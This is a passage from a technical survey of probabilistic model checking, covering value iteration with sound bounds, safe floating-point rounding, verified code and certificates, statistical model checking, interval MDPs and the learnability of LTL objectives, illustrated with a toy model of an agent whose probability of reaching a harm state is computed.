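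Haddad and Monmege traced the problem to end components and found a repair, as Brázdil and colleagues did independently. Inside an end component, a policy can get from any state to any other with probability 1, so all its states have the same highest probability of reaching the target. The checker can therefore collapse the component into a single state and keep only the actions that may lead out of it. For the agent, this removes "wait" and leaves

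x(work) = max{x(ask), 0.02}.

Now 0.02 is the only solution. Every two rounds, the upper bound for "work" moves halfway to 0.02, from 1 to 0.51, then to 0.265 and 0.1425. After 41 rounds the gap between the bounds is below 10⁻⁶. A component with no exit and no target has the value 0. The repair is simpler for lowest probabilities. Every end component without a target gets the value 0, because a policy can stay in it forever.

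In principle, a program could avoid upper bounds by running enough rounds for the worst case. For the agent without "wait", a bound on the number of rounds in Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues (2025), *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs*, gives about 5.2 million, while interval iteration needs 41.

*Stopping Criteria for Value Iteration on Concurrent Stochastic Reachability and Safety Games* (2025) gave the first sound stopping rule for value iteration on games in which several players choose at the same time. Its algorithm finds components where play could get stuck and lowers their upper bounds to the best value a player can get by leaving.

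### Sound and optimistic value iteration

Quatmann and Katoen's *sound value iteration* computes its bounds from two numbers for each state s: the probability p(s) of reaching the target within k steps, and the probability r(s) that the outcome is still undecided after k steps. On a Markov chain, if h is the highest true probability among the undecided states and s is a state that has it, then h ≤ p(s) + r(s) × h, so h ≤ p(s) / (1 − r(s)). The largest of these ratios over all undecided states is therefore an upper bound on h, and the smallest is a lower bound on the lowest true probability. In the three-state chain, the only ratio after one step is 10⁻⁷ / (2·10⁻⁷) = 0.5, so the method finds the exact answer in one round. On a large set of benchmarks, the speed-up was smaller, about 20% on average.

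*Optimistic value iteration* (Hartmanns and Kaminski, 2019) first runs ordinary value iteration until it meets the usual stopping criterion. It then guesses an upper bound by adding a small amount to every value, and tests the guess by applying the equations to it once. If no value rises, the guess is an upper bound, because value iteration from 0 starts below the guess, can never rise above it, and converges to the true probabilities. If the test fails, the program continues value iteration with a smaller stopping threshold and guesses again.

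The test works even with the agent's waiting loop. A guess slightly above 0.02 for "work", "ask" and "execute" passes immediately, without collapsing. Optimistic value iteration may run forever on some models, but it stopped on all 94 benchmark instances in Hartmanns and Kaminski's comparison. It usually took less than 50% longer than ordinary value iteration, which returned wrong results on several instances. In *The revised practitioner's guide to MDP model checking algorithms*, Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues (2026) call value iteration, including the optimistic version, a sensible default, though other algorithms do better in some settings.

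### Exact arithmetic and rounding

The bounds above are certain if the program calculates with exact numbers. It can store every probability as a fraction, but the numerator and denominator grow with each round. After 1,000 rounds on the three-state chain, the denominator has about 6,700 digits, and the value is still only 0.0001.

Exact tools therefore often use *policy iteration*, which picks an action in each state, solves the resulting linear equations, switches to better actions, and repeats until no switch helps. The answer is exact, but solving the equations by Gaussian elimination takes time that grows with the cube of the number of states. *Formally Verified Solution Methods for Infinite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2022) found its own version of the method practical only for small problems, although Storm's exact mode solved more of the test problems.

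Most tools instead use 64-bit *floating-point numbers*. These cannot represent many simple fractions exactly, such as 1/10, so the computer rounds after each operation. The errors are tiny but can add up. A Patriot missile battery in Saudi Arabia multiplied its clock reading by a rounded 1/10. After 100 hours of operation, its calculation of an incoming missile's position was off by more than half a kilometre. It failed to intercept the missile, and 28 people died.

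Rounding can also undo the guarantees of a sound algorithm. Hartmanns used a small Markov chain that reaches its target with probability 0.5 + 10⁻¹⁸, which violates P≤0.5[F target]. A 64-bit number can't hold the difference, so the sum becomes 0.5. PRISM, Storm and mcsta could all wrongly report that the chain satisfies the requirement, even when using a sound algorithm. The exact modes of PRISM and Storm gave the right answer. An error of 10⁻¹⁸ rarely matters, but it shows that the promised bounds aren't strict. Ordinary probabilities can also produce such small numbers. If each attempt fails with probability 0.1 regardless of the others, 18 failures in a row have probability 10⁻¹⁸.

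Hartmanns fixed this by rounding every operation on the lower bound down and every operation on the upper bound up. The interval then always contains the true probability. If the threshold in a requirement lies inside the interval, the program should return "unknown", as Hartmanns's program did for the small chain. Rounding outwards can prevent the bounds from getting as close as the user asked, in which case the program returns a wider interval.

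Safe rounding can be slow because the processor has to change its rounding direction repeatedly. On 31 benchmark instances, Hartmanns removed almost all of this overhead by updating all the lower bounds first and then all the upper bounds, which takes only two changes per iteration. Some newer processors have instructions that each specify their own rounding direction, and using them made the slowdown negligible. A compiler can still introduce errors by reusing a result computed before a change of direction, so Hartmanns inspected the machine code by hand.

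### A program with a proof

Mistakes in proofs and programs can also cause wrong results. The published pseudocode for sound value iteration had a small omission that affects only one of the 78 models in a standard collection, the Quantitative Verification Benchmark Set. In mcsta, an implementation of interval iteration for expected rewards failed to converge on some inputs. When Brázdil and colleagues revised the 2014 paper that contained their stopping rule, they found that some of its proofs were for slightly different algorithms than the ones it presented.

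Kohlen and colleagues implemented interval iteration and proved the implementation correct in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. They first proved that interval iteration with real numbers always encloses the true probabilities and converges to them, and that collapsing end components preserves the highest probabilities. They then replaced each real number with a floating-point number that bounds it from below or above, and proved that the algorithm's operations preserve these bounds. Multiplying negative numbers can break the bounds. For example, −2 is a lower bound for 1, but (−2) × (−2) = 4 is not a lower bound for 1 × 1. They therefore allow only non-negative numbers, which is enough for probabilities.

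The final theorem is about code in LLVM, a low-level language that compilers translate into machine code. For a well-formed MDP, it guarantees that the true probability in every state lies between the two numbers the code returns. It does not guarantee that these numbers are close, because the convergence proof applies only to real numbers. The theorem also does not cover the program that reads the model, the code that converts its fractions into floating-point numbers, or the code that collapses end components. Kohlen and colleagues proved that the mathematical transformation for collapsing end components is correct, but not the program that carries it out.

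The verified code was built into mcsta and tested on 49 benchmark instances with 1 million to 100 million states. The bounds came within 10⁻⁶ of each other every time, and the code was about as fast as two unverified implementations. Earlier verified programs for MDPs had used exact arithmetic and were too slow to compete.

### Certificates

Instead of verifying the program that computes a probability, one can verify its answer. Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs*, have the model checker output a *certificate*, a list of numbers that a much simpler program can check. This certificate shows that the agent's highest probability of harm is exactly 0.02, with "wait" still in the model:

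| State | Value | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| harm | 1 | 0 |
| execute | 0.02 | 1 |
| work | 0.02 | 2 |
| ask | 0.02 | 2 |
| done | 0 | ∞ |

The checker confirms the upper bound by applying the equations once and making sure that no value rises, as in optimistic value iteration. For the lower bound, no value may fall, but this check alone is not enough. The values 1 for "work" and 0.51 for "ask" would also pass, and they would wrongly imply that harm is certain.

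The distances rule this out. Every state with a positive value needs a finite distance to the target. In each state outside the target, some action that preserves the state's value must have a possible next state whose distance is at least one less. If "work" had the value 1, only "wait" would preserve it, since asking is worth 0.51 and executing 0.02. But "wait" leads back to "work", so the distance of "work" would have to be greater than itself. If "work" has the value 0.02, executing preserves it, and the distances in the table satisfy the rule.

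Exact policy iteration produces valid certificates as a by-product. Interval iteration with ordinary rounding often does not, because even a small rounding error can move a value in the wrong direction. Chatterjee and colleagues got the best results from interval iteration by combining safe rounding with *smoothing*, where each iteration moves a value only 95% of the way to its newly computed value.

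They tested the method on 366 instances from the Quantitative Verification Benchmark Set and 71 further models, added because the benchmark set has no models with non-trivial end components. Exact policy iteration or the improved interval iteration solved and certified 396 instances, about nine in ten. Each method solved many instances that the other could not, so exact arithmetic was more practical than its reputation suggests. Producing a certificate usually multiplied the running time by at most 2 for policy iteration and by 1.5 to 4 for interval iteration. On models with more than ten million states, certification usually exceeded the 15-minute time limit.

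Chatterjee and colleagues also proved in Isabelle/HOL that valid certificates give correct bounds, and generated a verified checker from the proof. Using the checker roughly doubled the total running time of exact policy iteration on the instances that still finished. The checker usually needed less than 30 seconds for models with up to a million states, much of it spent reading the input files. The code that reads these files and the code that builds the MDP from the user's description are both unverified. Certificates for ω-regular properties remain future work, so for most LTL formulas a certificate would cover only the last step, computing the probability of reaching an accepting component.

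Certificates let developers change the model checker freely, because the certificate checker will catch any wrong bound that results. Checking certificates helped Chatterjee and colleagues find bugs in their own additions to Storm. But the certificate checker needs the whole MDP as input, which Kohlen and colleagues think may limit its speed. Their verified code handled models with tens of millions of states, whereas producing certificates usually timed out before models reached that size.

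### Errors in the model

A certificate cannot show that the model is wrong. Suppose the three-state chain gives the probability of moving to "fail" as 10⁻⁷, but in the real system it is 2·10⁻⁷. The real system then reaches "goal" with probability 1/3, but interval iteration still returns 0.5, and a verified checker accepts the certificate because 0.5 is correct for the model as written. An input error of 10⁻⁷ changes the answer by about 0.17. Brázdil and colleagues consider it reasonable to assume exact transition probabilities for formally defined protocols, but less so for real-world systems with complicated dynamics, where the effects of an action can only be approximated.

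## When can simulation replace exhaustive computation?

Fifteen copies of the agent have more than 30 billion combined states, but a program that simulates them only has to store the current state of each copy. *Statistical model checking* avoids state explosion this way. It simulates many independent runs, checks the formula on each, and draws a conclusion about the formula's probability from the share of runs that satisfy it. The conclusion can be wrong if the runs happen to be unrepresentative, but the user sets a limit on the probability of such an error in advance.

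Statistical model checking only requires a model that a program can simulate. Zuliani, Platzer and Clarke (2013), in *Bayesian Statistical Model Checking with Application to Stateflow/Simulink Verification*, mention a biochemical model with about 10⁴⁰ states that they had checked this way.

A user may want to estimate the probability to within some margin, or only to test whether it is above a threshold. A test often needs far fewer runs, because it can stop as soon as it is clear which side of the threshold the probability is on, even if its value is still uncertain.

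### How many runs are enough?

Let p be the true probability of the formula and p̂ the share of n simulated runs that satisfy it. Okamoto proved in 1959 that p̂ exceeds p by ε or more with probability at most e^(−2nε²). The same holds for falling short by ε or more, so the chance of an error that large in either direction is at most 2e^(−2nε²). To keep this chance at or below δ, we need

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

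For an error of at most 0.01 with 95% confidence (ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05), the formula gives 18,445 runs. This number doesn't depend on the size of the model, although each run of a larger model may take longer. The number of runs grows much faster as ε shrinks than as δ shrinks. Reducing δ tenfold to 0.005 raises it to 29,958, while reducing ε tenfold to 0.001 raises it to 1.8 million.

The runs have to be independent and fairly chosen, which is easy to get wrong on a cluster of computers. Runs that satisfy the formula may take more or less time than runs that violate it. D'Argenio, Legay and colleagues (2014) point out in *Smart Sampling for Lightweight Verification of Markov Decision Processes* that a program that collects results as they arrive will over-represent the quick runs.

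Okamoto's bound also requires more runs than necessary, because it does not account for how much p̂ varies. The *Clopper–Pearson interval* uses the exact distribution of the number of successes. It excludes a value of p if, under that value, the probability of a count at least as high as the observed one, or of a count at least as low, is below δ/2. Suppose 369 of 18,445 simulated runs of the agent end in harm. Okamoto's bound places the probability of harm between 0.01 and 0.03, and the Clopper–Pearson interval between about 0.018 and 0.022. The interval is widest when half the runs satisfy the formula, and even then 9,701 runs are enough for an error of 0.01 with 95% confidence (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024, *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*).

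### Intervals that are wrong too often

Many tools use neither method. A common choice is the textbook interval based on the normal distribution, whose width is estimated from the data. Suppose an agent does harm in one run out of a thousand, and we simulate 500 runs. The probability that none of them ends in harm is 0.61. In that case the interval runs from 0 to 0 and misses the true value, so a "95%" interval contains the true value only about 39% of the time.

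Budde and colleagues surveyed the default methods of current tools. Of the eight that estimate a probability from a fixed number of runs, five used a method that achieves the stated confidence, and three of those used Okamoto's wasteful bound. Of the ten that choose the number of runs to reach a requested precision, only two used a method that achieved the stated confidence. Most of the others compute an interval after every run and stop once it is narrow enough. This is unsound even with Clopper–Pearson intervals, because the interval is narrower when p̂ happens to be close to 0 or 1, so the program is more likely to stop when its estimate is too extreme.

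Budde and colleagues tested how often 95% confidence intervals contain the true value in practice, repeating each analysis 5,000 times on each of 44 benchmark problems. The task was to estimate expected rewards, which are averages of quantities such as the number of messages sent. Textbook intervals from 1,000 runs contained the true value significantly less than 95% of the time on 10 problems, and only 90.8% of the time in the worst case. When simulation stopped once the interval looked narrow enough, coverage was significantly too low on 16 problems and fell to 72.3% in the worst case. A sound method based on Hoeffding's inequality, which generalises Okamoto's bound, had no such failures, but when given a required precision it exceeded the ten-minute time limit on 39 problems.

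For probabilities, they recommend calculating in advance how many runs the Clopper–Pearson interval needs in the worst case. A program can also spend part of the permitted error on a rough first estimate and use it to calculate how many further runs it needs. (Confidence sequences, which the next section covers, remain valid however often one looks at the data.)

Better intervals save fewer samples when a program has to estimate many probabilities at once. *What Are the Odds?* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) studies programs that estimate every transition probability of an MDP and then analyse the resulting model. Such a program has to divide the permitted error probability among all the transitions, so each estimate needs higher confidence, which shrinks the advantage over Hoeffding's inequality. On the paper's benchmarks, switching to Clopper–Pearson reduced the number of samples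 by a factor of 1.2 to 1.44.

A much larger reduction came from not estimating probabilities that have no effect on the answer, such as those of steps inside an end component. All the improvements together reduced the number of samples needed on nine problems by factors of 2 to 134. The largest reduction was on a network protocol, from 61,140 samples to 455.

Meggendorfer and two coauthors also recommended the Wilson interval with continuity correction, which performed about as well as Clopper–Pearson. In a later paper with Budde and others, the same three classed it as unsound because its coverage falls slightly below the stated confidence level when that level is high and p is close to 0 or 1.

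### Testing against a threshold

Checking whether the agent satisfies P≥0.95[G ¬harm] doesn't require the exact probability p that it avoids harm. *Probabilistic Verification of Discrete Event Systems Using Acceptance Sampling* (Younes and Simmons, 2002) used this fact to apply Wald's *sequential probability ratio test* to model checking. The user first chooses a value on each side of the threshold, say 0.96 and 0.94. After every run, the program updates a ratio, which is the probability of the results so far if p were 0.94 divided by their probability if p were 0.96.

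The ratio starts at 1. A harmless run multiplies it by 0.94/0.96, or about 0.98, and a harmful run multiplies it by 0.06/0.04 = 1.5. If the user allows a 1% chance of error in each direction, the program accepts the requirement once the ratio falls to 1/99 and rejects it once the ratio reaches 99. It accepts after 219 harmless runs in a row, and each harmful run cancels about 19 harmless ones. The agent's true probability of a harmless run is 0.98, so the test takes about 370 runs on average. Estimating the probability to within 0.01 with 99% confidence would take 26,492 runs by Okamoto's bound.

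The range from 0.94 to 0.96 is the *indifference region*. If p lies inside it, the error guarantee doesn't apply, so the user must accept either answer. The test needs this region because the ratio would always be 1 if the two values were equal. The test is slowest when p lies inside the region. At p = 0.95 it takes roughly 2,500 runs on average, and narrowing the region increases that number. Zuliani and colleagues note that the expected number of runs can even be much larger than a good fixed-size test would need.

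### The Bayesian method

Zuliani and colleagues avoid the indifference region by treating p as a random quantity. A *prior* distribution describes what the user believes about p before the first run. They use Beta distributions, whose density at u is proportional to

u^(a−1) × (1 − u)^(b−1).

With a = b = 1, every value of p is equally likely. If x of n runs satisfy the formula, Bayes' theorem gives a *posterior* distribution, which is again a Beta distribution, with parameters a + x and b + n − x. To compute it, the program only has to count the runs that satisfy the formula and those that don't.

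To test whether p is above a threshold θ, the program computes the *Bayes factor* after every run:

B = P(results | p > θ) / P(results | p < θ).

It accepts the requirement if B exceeds a chosen number T, rejects it if B is below 1/T, and otherwise simulates another run. Take the uniform prior, θ = 0.9, and n runs that all satisfy the formula. The posterior probability that p is below 0.9 is then 0.9^(n+1), and dividing the posterior odds by the prior odds of 1 to 9 gives

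B = 9 × (1/0.9^(n+1) − 1).

With T = 1,000, the program accepts after 44 runs.

Zuliani and colleagues proved that the probability of a wrong answer is at most 1/T, whatever the prior. This bound applies to the error averaged over the prior on p, not to each value of p, and if p is just below the probability threshold, the chance of a wrong answer can be far higher than 1/T. Dropping the indifference region therefore doesn't make close cases easier to decide.

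For estimation, the program simulates runs until an interval of the requested width around the posterior mean contains, say, 99% of the posterior probability.

### The fuel-control experiment

Zuliani and colleagues tested both procedures on a model of a fuel controller for a petrol engine. The controller uses sensors to keep the ratio of air to fuel near 14.6. If one sensor fails, it supplies more fuel to compensate, and if two or more fail, it shuts the engine down. The researchers added random faults to three sensors, each lasting one second. The property was

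¬F≤100 G≤1 (fuel flow = 0),

with time in seconds: at no point in the first 100 seconds does a full second without fuel begin. They used uniform priors and T = 1,000, and estimated the probability to within 0.01 with 99% coverage.

| Mean seconds between faults, per sensor | Probability at least 0.9? | Probability at least 0.99? | Estimate | Runs for the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 7, 8 | no (8 runs) | no (2 runs) | 0.356 | 15,205 |
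| 10, 8, 9 | no (710 runs) | no (8 runs) | 0.853 | 8,331 |
| 20, 10, 20 | yes (44 runs) | no (1,626 runs) | 0.984 | 1,121 |
| 30, 30, 30 | yes (44 runs) | yes (239 runs) | 0.996 | 227 |

The tests were fast when the probability was far from the threshold. In the hardest case, with a probability of 0.984 and a threshold of 0.99, the program took 67 minutes on a desktop computer. The statistical calculations took about one second of that time. Estimation was fastest for probabilities close to 1.

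A fixed-sample bound, which Zuliani and colleagues computed with ln(1/δ) instead of ln(2/δ), required 23,026 runs in every row. The Bayesian estimate needed about a hundredth of that in the last row but two thirds in the first. For p = 0.5, where the Bayesian method is slowest, separate simulations took 16,582 runs on average. A Clopper–Pearson interval would need about 16,700 in the worst case, so for probabilities near 0.5 the saving comes from avoiding a loose bound, not from the Bayesian approach. For probabilities near 0 and 1, the Bayesian method saves runs because it can stop early.

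A prior concentrated near the true probability cut the 710 runs to 255 and the 1,626 to 1,463. But the researchers got this prior by first estimating the probability with their own program, which took extra computation. They consider a uniform prior good enough in practice, because runs take little computation and eventually outweigh any prior that doesn't rule out the true value. Meggendorfer and colleagues left Bayesian intervals out of their recommendations because they saw no way to justify a prior for a system they knew so little about.

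### Rare events

An estimate with an error of 0.01 is too coarse to show that the probability of failure is below one in 10,000. If that probability were one in 10,000 or more, n runs would all succeed with probability at most 0.9999ⁿ, which falls below 5% at n = 29,956. About 30,000 runs without a failure therefore support the claim with 95% confidence, and a test that allows one failure needs about 47,000 runs. Showing that the probability is below one in a billion takes about three billion runs without a failure.

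*Importance sampling* makes failures more common in the simulation and corrects for this afterwards. Suppose a run of the agent causes harm with probability 10⁻⁶. We change the simulation so that harm occurs with probability 0.5, and count each harmful run as 10⁻⁶/0.5 = 2 × 10⁻⁶ of a failure. The average over 10,000 runs then has a standard error of about 1% of the true probability. Ordinary simulation would need about ten billion runs for the same accuracy.

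The weights can be calculated only if the original probabilities are known. A badly chosen change to them can also make the estimate worse. If it makes some paths to failure rarer, those paths have very large weights but may never occur in the sample, and the estimate will then be too low even though it looks precise.

*Splitting* keeps the probabilities unchanged and divides the path to a failure into stages. Suppose that three safeguards must fail one after another, each with probability 0.01. We simulate 10,000 runs up to the first safeguard, which fails in about 100 of them. From the states these 100 runs have reached, we start 10,000 new runs towards the second safeguard, and then do the same for the third. Multiplying the three observed shares gives an estimate of about 10⁻⁶ with a relative standard error of about 17%, whereas 30,000 ordinary runs would probably contain no failure.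 The method needs intermediate stages, so it wouldn't help with the agent's harm, which happens in a single step from "execute".

### Formulas without a time bound

A simulation has to stop. If every temporal operator has a time bound, a finite part of the run is always enough to decide the formula, and adding the bounds of nested operators gives the most that could be needed. The fuel-control property needs at most 100 + 1 = 101 seconds. Without time bounds, the formula may still be undecided when the simulation stops. An agent whose 50 requests have all been refused may still finish its task, and no finite prefix decides G F p.

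For F done, we can stop each run after a fixed number of steps. As in partial exploration, counting the undecided runs as failures gives a lower estimate, and counting them as successes gives an upper one. For G F p, the program has to detect when a run has entered a bottom component. This is easy if the component is a single state that visibly leads only to itself, as in most standard benchmarks for reachability.

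Otherwise the program can use a lower bound on the transition probabilities. If every possible step has probability at least 0.02, a run that visits a state 228 times has less than a 1% chance of missing any particular step out of it. So if a run has visited every state in some set that often without leaving the set, the set is probably a bottom component. Budde and colleagues point out that the program must remember the states it has visited, possibly every state in the model, and must reserve part of the permitted error for these guesses. With thousands of runs, each guess needs a confidence level much higher than 99%.

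### Simulating an MDP

Simulating an MDP requires a way to choose actions, and a simple one is to choose them at random. If the agent in "work" asks, executes or waits with probability 1/3 each, it obtains an approved execution with probability 1/3. Simulation can estimate this probability as precisely as we like, but we learn little about the MDP from the estimate because the probability ranges from 0 to 1 depending on the policy.

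Henriques, Martins and colleagues (2012), in *Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes*, instead let the program learn a bad policy. They wanted to check P≤θ[φ], where φ is something undesirable within a limited number of steps, so they looked for a policy that makes φ as likely as possible:

1. Start with a policy that chooses every action with equal probability, and simulate some runs.
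2. For each action in each state, calculate what share of the runs that used it satisfied φ.
3. Shift probability towards the actions with the highest shares, without ruling any action out, and simulate again.
4. After a number of rounds, fix the most probable action in each state and test the resulting Markov chain against θ with the Bayesian method.

If the test finds a probability above θ, the requirement is false, and the policy is a counterexample that engineers can use for debugging. If not, the program restarts, and after several failed searches it returns "probably true".

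The highest probability over all policies is at least as high as the probability under any one of them, so a single policy gives a lower bound. A policy with a low probability doesn't give an upper bound, because another policy may have a higher one. If each search succeeds with probability at least q, then T searches all fail with probability at most (1 − q)^T, or about one in a thousand for q = 0.5 and T = 10. But the user has to supply q, because the simulations don't provide it.

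The search worked well on models where a few decisions matter most. In a mutual exclusion protocol with 100 processes and about 10³¹ states, it took just under two hours to find a policy with an estimated probability of 0.987, against a true maximum of 0.988. For one version of a network protocol, PRISM needed four and a half hours to compute the maximum of 0.93, while the search refuted a bound of 0.9 in 69 seconds. The search was slower than PRISM on a wireless protocol with more symmetry, taking up to two minutes compared with 1.6 seconds.

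On large, unstructured random models, the best policies found after five hours typically reached a probability of about 20%, although the true maximum was usually above 60%. On such a model, the program would have incorrectly returned "probably true" for a bound of 0.5.

D'Argenio and colleagues objected that the shares in step 2 need not lead to the best policy, and that the restarts sometimes succeed only because they explore at random. Repeated testing also makes false alarms likely. If a program tests 100 policies that all meet the requirement, each with a 1% chance of error, it has up to a 63% chance of wrongly reporting a violation. The remedy is to make each test stricter, in this case by lowering its chance of error to about 0.01%.

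One simulation method picks policies at random and stores each as a single number, so it needs almost no memory for them. At every step, the program combines this number with the history of the run to seed a random number generator, which picks the action. The same number and history always lead to the same action, so the program can simulate one policy many times, even if the policy depends on the whole past. It first gives many policies a few runs each, then repeatedly drops the worse half and gives their share of the runs to the rest. For a wireless protocol, this took 1.2 million runs per result, compared with about 270 million when every policy got the same number of runs. In a model with about 5 × 10¹⁶ states, its estimates of the minimum probabilities for two deadlines were 0.496 and 0.745, and the true values were 0.5 and 0.75.

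The stated confidence covers only the policies that the program sampled. If the worst behaviour requires one particular choice out of two in each of 30 states, only about one random policy in a billion makes all 30 of those choices. To bound the probability under every policy, a program has to learn about the transitions.

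## What can be guaranteed when the transition probabilities are unknown?

A program that can only run a system has to estimate its transition probabilities. It can give each transition a confidence interval and check the formula against every model whose probabilities lie inside the intervals. This is safer than treating the estimates as exact, which leaves an error of unknown size in the result.

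Suppose we know that the agent in the Markov chain asks with probability 0.9, and we have estimated that the person approves with a probability a between 0.4 and 0.6. The probability of an approved execution is 0.9a / (0.1 + 0.9a), so it lies between 0.78 and 0.84. If the interval for a has 95% confidence, so does this interval. If several transition probabilities are unknown, we again have to divide the permitted error among them.

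### Interval MDPs

An *interval MDP* has a lower and an upper bound for each transition probability. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) follows the usual convention that, after each action, an imagined opponent called *nature* chooses any distribution within the bounds to try to make the formula fail. The checker looks for the policy with the highest probability of satisfying the formula against nature's worst choices.

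Nature can choose different probabilities on each visit to a state, even if the real system's probabilities never change. This makes the result safe but sometimes pessimistic. If a coin lands heads with a fixed probability between 0.4 and 0.6, then heads followed by tails has probability at least 0.24. But nature can set the probability of heads to 0.4 for the first toss and 0.6 for the second, which lowers the bound to 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16.

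Value iteration needs only one extra step. For each action, nature gives every possible next state its lower bound, then distributes the remaining probability, starting with the states that have the lowest values. This avoids listing all of nature's extreme choices, which number about 3.9 million when there are 21 possible next states, each with a probability between 1/42 and 3/42.

Bahmani and colleagues found that the difficulty depends on whether nature can set the probability of a possible transition to 0. They call an interval MDP *stable* if every transition is either impossible or has a lower bound above 0. For example, suppose the agent's policy is to ask until the person approves. If the probability of approval is between 0.01 and 0.6, the agent almost surely gets approval, whatever nature does. If the lower bound is 0, nature can set the probability of approval to 0 every time,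 so the guaranteed probability of ever getting approval drops from 1 to 0.

In a stable interval MDP, all models inside the intervals have the same graph and therefore the same end components. The checker can use automata that are good for MDPs, find the accepting end components as usual, and compute the worst-case probability of reaching them. For an unstable interval MDP, the checker must solve a stochastic game, using automata that are deterministic or good for games.

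In the unstable case, it is also no longer enough to maximise the probability of reaching states from which success is almost sure. In one of Bahmani and colleagues' examples, a policy succeeds with probability at least 2/3, but no policy can guarantee reaching such a state with probability above 1/3. Nature can keep the run from reaching one by holding it in its current state, but a run that stays in that state forever also satisfies the requirement.

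They tested their algorithms for stable models on models of a drone and a spacecraft. The drone models had up to 2,430 states and 14.9 million transitions. On one model with 1,600 states, an exact method that repeatedly improves nature's choices converged in about five rounds. Formulas that combined safety with a nested liveness requirement, such as F G reach ∧ G ¬deadlock, were consistently among the slowest to check.

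### Checking while data arrive

The first intervals are often too wide to be useful, so most programs collect more samples, recompute the intervals and check again until the lower and upper probabilities are close. Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues argue in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) that most published versions of this loop are unsound because they use the whole permitted error probability in every round. This is the same mistake as stopping a simulation once its interval looks narrow enough.

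With enough rounds, some interval is certain to miss the true value. A standard interval's width shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of samples. But by the law of the iterated logarithm, the observed average almost surely differs from the true value by more than any fixed multiple of 1/√n infinitely often.

One fix is to allot half the permitted error probability to the first round, a quarter to the second, and so on, but this can waste a lot of data. With n samples, the width of an interval with error probability δ is roughly proportional to √(ln(1/δ)/n). If each round adds the same number of samples, ln(1/δ) grows as fast as n, so the width never approaches zero.

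A *confidence sequence* is a series of intervals that are all correct at once with probability at least 1 − δ, however long the series continues. Let q be a candidate value for the probability that an execution does harm. The program keeps a score for q, which starts at 1. Before each execution, it uses the earlier outcomes to predict the next one. After the execution, it multiplies the score by the probability it predicted for the actual outcome and divides by that outcome's probability under q.

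If q is the true value, the expected score is always 1, and the probability that the score ever exceeds 1/δ is at most δ. The program can therefore discard q as soon as its score exceeds 1/δ. The values that remain form the current interval.

The intervals are wider because they must be valid at every moment. Suppose 500 executions cause no harm and δ = 0.05. The confidence sequence, with predictions based on a uniform prior, gives an upper limit of 1.8% on the probability of harm. A Clopper–Pearson interval gives 0.7%, but it is valid only if the tester decided in advance to stop at 500 executions.

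Kueffner and colleagues' best method applies the same kind of test to the whole distribution over next states. It bounds only the expected value after the step, which is all that value iteration needs, instead of estimating each probability separately. On 16 benchmark models, it took on average 1.3 times as many samples as the best method for each model. A 2019 method, the only earlier one that the researchers consider sound, took 50 times as many. Much of this gap has little to do with confidence sequences, since the 2019 method took only about six times as many samples once it used Clopper–Pearson intervals and divided the error better.

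These guarantees assume that the possible transitions are known. If they aren't, the program needs a lower bound on the probability of every possible transition so that it can rule out unseen ones after enough samples. Simulators do the same to find bottom components. Sometimes the states are unknown too. Mao and colleagues learned their slot-machine model from logs of inputs and outputs by arranging the observed sequences in a tree and merging nodes whose later outputs had similar frequencies.

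Without any such knowledge, a finite sample can't determine what happens in the long run. A coin that has landed tails a thousand times may have no heads at all, or it may have a tiny probability of heads, in which case heads almost surely comes up eventually.

### Which formulas can be learned?

In *reinforcement learning*, a program learns a policy by trying actions in a system whose transition probabilities it doesn't know. Ideally, we could tell in advance how many samples it needs. A formula is *PAC-learnable* (for "probably approximately correct") if some program, given ε and δ, returns a near-optimal policy on every MDP with probability at least 1 − δ. Near-optimal means that the policy's probability of satisfying the formula is within ε of the maximum. The number of samples must be bounded by a polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ, the number of states and the number of actions.

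In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) proved that an LTL formula is PAC-learnable exactly when, for some number H, the first H states of any run determine whether the run satisfies the formula. For example, F≤100 done is learnable, but F done and G ¬harm are not. The result holds even if the program can sample any action in any state directly.

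The proof uses two MDPs with a starting state g, a goal h and a trap q. The system can never leave h or q. In g, the program can choose between actions a and b:

| Action in g | First MDP | Second MDP |
|---|---|---|
| a | h with probability p, otherwise stay in g | q with probability p, otherwise stay in g |
| b | q with probability p, otherwise stay in g | h with probability p, otherwise stay in g |

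The formula is F h. In the first MDP, always choosing action a reaches h with probability 1, and always choosing action b reaches it with probability 0. In the second MDP, the probabilities are swapped.

Suppose none of the program's N samples left g. The samples then give no information about which MDP the program is in. Any policy it returns leaves g through action a with some probability x and through b with probability 1 − x. The policy reaches h with probability x in the first MDP and 1 − x in the second, so for ε below 1/2 it can't be within ε of the maximum in both. Even if the program picks its policy at random, it fails in at least one of the MDPs with probability at least 1/2.

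The probability that N samples all stay in g is at least (1 − p)ᴺ. To keep the total probability of failure at or below δ, the program needs ½(1 − p)ᴺ ≤ δ, or

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p).

For δ = 0.1, this is 1,609 samples if p is one in a thousand, and 1.6 million if p is one in a million. The program isn't given p, and for any fixed N, some p makes N too small. If p = 1/(100N), all N samples stay in g about 99% of the time.

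A finite horizon removes the problem because a tiny transition probability then has little effect. If p is one in a million, each action reaches h within 100 steps with probability at most 0.0001, so the policy's choice between them hardly matters.

The same construction works for every formula that no finite horizon decides. Each such formula has a run that ends in a loop, and however many times the loop has repeated, the run can still leave it in a way that changes whether the formula is satisfied. For G ¬harm, the run could alternate between "work" and "ask" until a step into "harm" violates the formula. The proof replaces g with the loop.

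Yang and colleagues also ran existing learning algorithms on these two MDPs, with values of p from 0.1 down to 0.001 and up to 100,000 samples. They counted a policy as good enough if it was within 0.1 of the maximum. As p fell, the number of samples needed for a 90% chance of finding such a policy rose steeply, so a user who doesn't know p can't tell whether an algorithm has had enough samples.

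### What has to give

The simplest way around the theorem is to add a deadline to the formula, but then nothing is guaranteed about what happens after the deadline. Another is to have the program output a bound on how far its policy is from the maximum, instead of requiring a given accuracy. In the worst case, that bound is 1, which holds for every policy.

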